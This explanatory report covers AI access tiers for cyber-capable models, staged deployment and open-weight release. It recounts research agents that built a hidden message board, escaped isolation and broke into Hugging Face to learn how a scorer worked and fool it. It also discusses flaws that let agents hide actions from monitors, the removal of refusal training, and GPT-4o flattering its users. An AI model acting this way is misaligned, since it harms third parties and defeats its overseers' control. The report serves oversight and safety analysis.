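In February 2026, OpenAI began letting individual users verify their identity automatically so that its cyber safeguards would hinder them less. A small set of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. By April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For the highest tiers, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work.

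OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a security flaw that was already public. The ordinary model refuses to write a working attack but helps with the fix in other ways. With trusted access, the same model writes the attack so that a team can test its fix, but refuses to use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also use the attack on a live system, for approved users with permission to test that system. OpenAI says this version is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

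Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, has fewer restrictions. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access, along with $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure freely available software.

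| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Verified individuals and teams, with closer vetting at the top | Anyone for Fable 5; vetted partners for Mythos 5 |
| What differs between users | Whether they have the model at all | How much the safeguards block, and whether they get a more permissive version | How much the safeguards block |
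| Later change | Joined the Cyber Verification Program in October | OpenAI now offers gated access through Daybreak, in Blue and Red tiers | Successor models, with Mythos 5.1 in all three of Anthropic's tiers |

Withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, also denies the public its uses in medicine, teaching and other fields. The split product avoids this loss but exposes the safeguards to anyone who wants to attack them. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, which uses the split design. The work may have been nearly complete on 2 June, but outsiders had little chance to find out in a week what had changed.

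### A hospital asks for help

A regional hospital that wants to find flaws in an appointment system its own programmers wrote may not need special access, because anyone can use Anthropic's public models to look for flaws in source code they own. The hospital's security team is more likely to be blocked when it tries to prove that someone could exploit a flaw, or when it examines a malicious file from a staff computer.

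Defense Access covers both tasks. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's October announcement, lists regional hospitals among the organisations that qualify. Red Team Access would make sense only if the hospital had staff whose main job was testing its network by attacking it. If it hires a firm for this, the firm should apply in its own name. Specialized Access would be too much, since operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for it.

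An administrator applies once for the whole hospital, using an account with the hospital's email domain. The application requires the administrator's government photo ID, the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and a description of what the security team does. The hospital must attest that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials its software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will have to use a login method that resists phishing and stop using long-lived keys. Once approved, it should put the security team in a separate workspace. On Anthropic's smaller Team plan, access applies to every user, so a receptionist would get the same relaxed safeguards as the security staff.

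If a team member lends the account to a contractor, the person using it is no longer the one Anthropic checked, and the contractor's work is recorded under someone else's name. The contractor might also use the account to test another client's systems, which the hospital's approval does not cover. The hospital could then lose access because of work it knew nothing about.

A stolen account is worse, because the thief gets the relaxed safeguards and perhaps the team's past conversations, which may describe flaws that nobody has repaired. Monitoring would be more likely to catch a thief who turned to other targets than one who asked about the hospital's own systems, since the account exists for that purpose. Replacing keys every week limits how long a copied key works, but does not stop someone who has taken over an employee's computer. If Anthropic's test is a fair guide, the safeguards on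 a Defense Access account would still interrupt most of a thief's multistage attacks, while those on a Red Team account would block almost nothing.

Data retention is another problem for a hospital. The team has to keep patients' records out of its requests, or Anthropic may store them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

### Did the head start work?

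Developers justify restricted access mainly as a way to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic had reason to think it was ahead of other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" in a draft it accidentally made public in March.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the roughly 50 defenders working with the company had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

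Repair went much more slowly. Maintainers of open-source projects had repaired 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because it was early in the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce.

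By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 repairs had been released, about 7% of the number of flaws. That percentage is rough because the partners' figures come from 33 reports by organisations that classified their findings differently, and because one repair can fix several flaws. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but finding more flaws would not mean that defenders had repaired a larger share.

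OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but Mythos Preview was stronger on some other tests, including two benchmarks for developing working attacks. On 2 June, Anthropic was still predicting that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, though at least one was already close.

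Experts got past the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 in six hours, but less skilled attackers may have had to wait several months for a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic's schedule was also short. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, when a maintainer who had received a report on 7 April still had until 6 July under the 90-day convention.

The head start therefore helped most where the people who found a flaw could also repair it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies using a public Claude model repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. Volunteers who maintain software that others depend on gained less, since finding more flaws is of little use to people who have time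 to fix only a few. Anthropic now says it wants to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and distributing the repairs. More staff for maintainers would probably have helped as much as a longer period of exclusive access.

### Who is left outside

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power over the security industry. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners. This let them learn what the model could do and prepare their products before smaller competitors could try it.

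Confidentiality terms made this advantage larger. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a member of Congress asked Anthropic to reconsider its nondisclosure agreements while health systems were still hoping to join. Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for confidentiality at the start, and that it had since changed the terms so they could share key information outside the programme. Anthropic can also point out that fixing a widely used operating system protects small firms as well as large ones. This is a good reason to start with companies whose code everyone uses, but it applies less well to companies that joined because they sell security.

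Developers also subsidise organisations that could not otherwise afford the models. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders of water systems, electricity grids, local governments and similar services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that its Daybreak scheme already had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. A small water company may benefit greatly from this credit, and may also become a paying customer when it runs out. Subsidies do not always include access to the strongest models. StateScoop describes an Anthropic scheme for American state and local governments that provided credits for the company's public models and kept Mythos separate.

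Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access but not for the two higher tiers. Anthropic can check a company's registration and hold the company responsible for its staff, which is harder with someone working alone. But the rule excludes some of the people who are best at finding flaws. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) had already asked how to stop structured access from entrenching inequality among AI researchers.

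*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that countries outside the United States depend on American companies that the American government can overrule. The government did so in June, when its order about foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The commentary predicts that more governments will build their own models or turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

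Both developers have since given more organizations access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, joined in June. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also lists national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a ministry in Ukraine. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Most of these users belong to American alliances or work closely with them. A small country without such ties has less reason to expect access, even though its hospitals may run the same software.

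In most of these cases, a private company decides who is trustworthy. RUSI's commentary accepts that tiers can be reasonable but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again. Its criteria are public but leave much to judgement. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

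OpenAI says it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to grant access using clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and plans to automate more of the process. Automatic checks would treat small and large firms more alike and leave less room for favouritism. But they verify people's identities more reliably than their intentions, and OpenAI first released its most permissive models to a limited group of vetted users.

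Shevlane anticipated the objection about private power and answered it in two ways. He argued that giving everyone a model does not spread power evenly, because governments and large companies are often best placed to use it. He also argued that open publication gives people the freedom to use a technology but no say in the rules that govern it. These are good arguments against treating openness as a solution to inequality, but they do not show that the developer should choose the users. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing in the medium term. In the programme it launched six months later, Anthropic still decides who gets access and involves the US government for the highest tier.

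## Widening use in stages, from company staff to the public, and withdrawing a model

Access tiers determine who may use which capabilities, but not when each group gets access. If a developer admits everyone on the same day, any remaining fault can affect all users at once. Admitting one group at a time lets the developer use what happens in each group to decide whether to admit the next. To do this, it has to know beforehand what it wants to learn from each group and what would make it stop the rollout.

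OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing larger and larger versions. Developers of hosted models now mostly widen the audience in stages, starting with their own staff. The table shows a full sequence, though developers often merge stages or run two at once.

| Stage | Question it should answer | Signal that should stop it | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal deployment, with a few staff and closed-off systems | Does the model stay within its tasks and its test environment? | Any attempt to reach systems or data outside the task, even a failed one | Nearly everything, if the environment holds |
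| Wider internal use | Can staff trust it with real code, data and permissions? | Unauthorised changes, or actions that the monitors missed | Access and permissions; the model's past work is harder to trace |
| Outside partners | Do the safeguards hold for skilled people with other systems? | A universal jailbreak, or damage to a partner's systems | Access, with little disruption; not the answers partners have kept |
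| Paying users | What do strangers do with it, including hostile ones? | Serious misuse that grows faster than the developer can block it | Access and features, at some cost to customers |
| General availability | Which harms appear only at scale or after months? | Serious harm that better filters or narrower access cannot reduce | Future use of the hosted model; not its past effects |

A failed attempt should be enough to stop the first stage, because stopping does little harm at that point and attempts are more common than successes. With millions of users, some attempts are certain, so the signals for stopping later stages have to be rates, or harms that the safeguards cannot reduce. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, before any customer relied on it.

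Keeping a model in one stage longer can't replace the next stage. Employees seldom attack their own company's model, and testing by security partners won't show how the model affects lonely teenagers.

### Why internal deployment is already a risk

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development because a deployed system is already doing useful work inside the company.

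A company has some reason to relax its safeguards at this stage, because it employs the users and controls the machines, and because researchers need helpful-only versions for capability tests. Some models used inside a company are also unfinished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

Inside the company, a model often has far wider permissions than it does as a customer's chatbot. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite a system's standing instructions, so a careless or malicious employee may do more harm with the system than a customer could.

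Developers also use their best models to build the next ones. Amodei has described Claude as playing a very active role in designing its successor. If a model writes training software, grades training answers or supplies examples for a new model to copy, a flaw in its work can reach the new model and remain there after the developer withdraws the first one.

Outsiders have little chance of noticing what happens with a model that only employees use, because it doesn't generate the complaints, independent research and press coverage that a public product does. Internal versions may also change continuously, with no release date to prompt new tests. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose plans and results go to the regulator before and during testing. Laws on frontier AI mostly apply at release and leave gaps over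 internal use.

This danger is a reason to apply more of the public product's safeguards inside the company. The internal stage is still worth keeping, because faults are easiest to correct there. Kwon and Casper illustrated the danger mostly with scenarios in early 2026, and OpenAI provided a real case a few months later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut many of their agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 12 May an agent that lacked a file used a service that many agents shared to leave a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the message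 board and the internet access at about that time.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, when the leaders of the response did not yet know how much the message board mattered. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

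METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

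A research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards in the version OpenAI sells.

The agents were trying to pass their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many already had the expected answers but believed the scorer would reject them because of how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, while others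 refused.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as one of its customers, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network, and on 20 July it found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Eight days passed between the first break-in and the alert that exposed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The message board in May, the alert in June and the compromised service in July would each have met the stopping condition for the first stage. OpenAI's staff had seen all three, but the company lacked a clear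 rule about who had to be told and who had to stop the run.

This account of the missed signs comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation concentrated on how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it notes.

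The evidence on safeguards supports Kwon and Casper's concern. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning. It used them on most coding by its staff and on many large training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

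### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI stopped and restarted different parts of its work over the next ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Stopped the ExploitGym test and began to contain the agents |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| By 18 August | Completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release |
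| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had held back for longer |
| 20 September | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models after a new incident |
| 1 October | Resumed both |

OpenAI acknowledges that the August pause did not halt all research, and that some work resumed under stronger controls while other work remained on hold.

The most useful change was to the rule for stopping a run. In June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The monitors are now meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting serious misconduct. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot. The two limits add up to an hour, which is short compared with the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, provided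 the monitors detect the misconduct.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, which helps explain why a company might leave some internal work unmonitored. OpenAI is also changing its training to teach models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

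Despite these changes, in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused work again. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors.

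Outside testers' findings give some reason for caution about that assurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. By then, a wider review of what its agents had done had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

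### What a quiet stage proves

How much a stage without incidents proves depends first on the number of runs, though the developer will want to take it as permission to continue.

The 3/n limit on behaviour tests also applies to a release stage that passes without a serious incident. If each run independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

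After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.03%. If the public then makes 10 million runs a day, that rate would produce 3,000 incidents daily. The true number may well be zero, but 10,000 clean runs are too few to rule out 3,000. To lower the bound to one incident a day, the developer would need 30 million clean runs, equal to three days of public use. A small stage can therefore rule out common faults but leave rare ones for the public to discover. That may be acceptable for rude answers, but hardly for break-ins.

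Even this bound is too optimistic in several situations. It applies only to runs like those the developer has already observed, and some failures occur only under unusual conditions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned for longer. A month of short, solvable tasks could have passed without a failure and revealed almost nothing about what the same agents would do with long, impossible ones.

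Attackers create another difficulty because they don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in a billion defeats the safeguards, employees doing ordinary work will almost never use it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the failure rate for that person is close to 100%, however low the average is.

The runs may also depend on one another. If a developer runs 100 tasks 100 times each, the bound from those 10,000 runs may be little better than the 3% from 100 independent runs. Failures can also spread from one agent to others. On OpenAI's message board, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, so a long period with few incidents could end in hundreds at once. Copies of a model also share weaknesses, so they may all fail at once when a new situation exposes one.

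A run with no recorded incidents is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed an incident. If the monitors catch half of all incidents, the bound doubles to about 6/n, and if they are switched off, a clean record provides no evidence. A significant update to the model also weakens the evidence, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

Developers can learn more from an early stage by counting near misses, such as blocked attempts to leave a test environment. Near misses are usually more common than serious incidents, so a few runs can reveal them. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

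### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

Astra was the first model that OpenAI took through these stages with a Critical rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in everyday work by staff.

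A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

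Some of Astra's own training stopped during the two-week August pause and then resumed on a smaller scale. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that access was at first limited to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said access would extend to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days.

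| Group | What it could use | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | The model under monitoring, with some work on hold | From August |
| A small group of testers | Advanced cyber capabilities | At launch |
| Selected organisations | The model with its cyber safeguards | From 3 September |
| Paying ChatGPT users and customers of the programming interface | The same, with refusals of advanced cyber requests | Planned for the days after |
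| Defenders in Daybreak Blue | More advanced defensive work | After the first testers |

OpenAI withheld the advanced cyber capabilities and released the rest. It also added a monitor to the public product to interrupt the model when the model appears to exceed its authority. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while in other products the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

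Before the release, OpenAI tested Astra on the kind of situation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This was a real improvement on a known failure, but a pre-release version of Astra still completed unrequested supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation, so a perfect record in one set of tempting situations did not carry over to another. Similarly, a model that causes no problems at one stage of release may still cause them at the next.

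The release came 27 days after the first warning and two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating. The delay was long enough to add and test safeguards, but the planned stage for selected organisations was only days long. Heavy use for a few days can reveal frequent faults and obvious jailbreaks, but a patient attacker may need weeks, and an organisation may take months to find out that someone has broken in. The limits on cyber capabilities are the more substantial form of staging because they continue after the public gets the model. OpenAI described its safeguards in detail before the launch but did not name a result that would stop it from giving the next group access, so outsiders can't tell whether the early groups could have changed its plan.

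### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of a developer withdrawing a model version from the public. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. This account follows OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

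OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreement, and OpenAI later concluded that its changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its usual tests before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the test and trial results were good.

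The trial with users was a stage as defined in the first table, and the model passed because OpenAI was measuring approval. With more users or more time, OpenAI would have reached the same wrong conclusion with greater confidence. The fault wasn't rare, so the 3/n bound doesn't explain the failure.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples online of the model praising absurd business ideas or endorsing a person's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The reversal was complete about five days after the rollout began.

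OpenAI afterwards promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

This withdrawal was easy because the previous version had been out of use for only days, OpenAI controlled every copy, and few people had built anything on the new version. OpenAI still could not take back the advice the model had already given. A model that only staff use can take longer to remove. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Agents can also leave behind material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, a relative of Astra, used material from the earlier attacks to regain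 administrator control of OpenAI's shared service.

Withdrawing a model gets harder as businesses come to depend on it. A company that builds a product on the model adjusts its instructions to the model's behavior, tests the results and trains its staff. A replacement may answer in another format or fail at a task that the old model handled, so the company has to repeat much of this work. If the product schedules a hospital's appointments or monitors a network for intruders, a sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm. The developer then has to weigh disruption it knows will happen against a danger it may not fully understand, and both grow as more people use the model. It also has its own revenue to consider.

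Even ordinary users object to losing a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the older model for paying subscribers within days because users complained. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more abruptly in June 2026, after an order from the American government. Customers had used Fable 5 for three weeks at most, and the security teams that Anthropic had vetted for Mythos 5 also lost access.

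Developers can make withdrawing a model less disruptive by preparing for it. They can keep the previous version ready to run, practise switching back to it before an emergency, and design the service so that they can turn off one tool or capability without removing the whole model. In their contracts, they can warn customers that they may withdraw a dangerous model without notice, and require those with critical uses to maintain a fallback. These preparations cost money, since a spare version occupies computing capacity and a fallback needs its own tests. A fallback from the same developer may also fail if it shares the original model's flaw.

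## Releasing model weights, which cannot be recalled

OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses that control, and can no longer monitor how people use their copies, screen that use with classifiers or ban accounts. A repaired version helps only if users choose to install it.

The remaining safeguard, refusal training, is easy to remove. In 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of its own open-weight model to comply with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its other abilities. Further training can also remove safeguards unintentionally. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that one of the best safeguards added after training soon stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia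 text.

Publishing weights also makes staged release very hard. Even in a small first group, one member can pass the file on, as somebody did with Stable Diffusion. The risk can grow after release because tools and training methods keep improving. In two years, people may get more out of the same weights than the developer's testers could before publication.

### What a developer should find out first

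A developer therefore needs to know what an attacker could turn the model into, as well as how the released version behaves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), points out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests, which shows little about a copy that no longer refuses. The researchers instead trained a copy to be harmful and tested it.

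The developer then compares the harmful copy with models that anyone can already download. If one of those is just as capable, publishing the weights adds little risk. The developer also has to judge whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the remaining risk.

OpenAI used this method before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version of the larger model as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in cyberattack. OpenAI did not release either version.

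| Compared with | Harmful version for biology | Harmful version for cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | Much better on several tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
| OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on three; about equal on tests by SecureBio | Equal or worse on every test |
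| Three leading open-weight models | Clearly better on one in-house test; level or slightly ahead on the others | Not compared |

The model first scored zero on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but it later beat the experts' baseline. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In the simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of its failures in the cyber tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, and training on security exercises did little to correct them.

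OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the larger model did not reach High for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattack, even after this training. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study has several weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival open-weight models towards harm, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it doesn't count against publishing the model. The other weaknesses do count against it, because the training data was limited, the tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the tasks an attacker would face. An attacker might also gain more by training the model on biology documents that OpenAI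 had filtered out. OpenAI measured what its own staff could achieve in mid-2025, but the weights will still be available when methods improve.

Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, and they expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for hosted models at that level cannot be applied to downloaded weights.

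### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Most attempts to protect downloadable models start with a finished model and either train it to refuse a dangerous subject or scramble what it knows about it. Attackers can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training, each a small change to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning the subject at all.

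The researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter of two filters removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the other, a classifier rechecked flagged documents during the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

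On a version of the test that hid the list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

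This is still modest protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power. The research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. Making one might be beyond most amateurs, but a government could easily afford it.

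#### Later results on smaller models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although frontier models are far larger than any in the study. The filtered models were slightly worse at biology, but they could still learn to refuse medical questions.

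In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and also used some of them, at intervals during training, to push the model away from medical knowledge. With a model of about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is still only roughly twenty books' worth of text, up from one.

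These figures are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, while *Deep Ignorance* used specialist questions. None of these figures shows how much text an attacker would need to restore dangerous knowledge to a frontier model.

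Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral proteins. Further training on the missing genomes can improve some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities.

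#### What filtering leaves open

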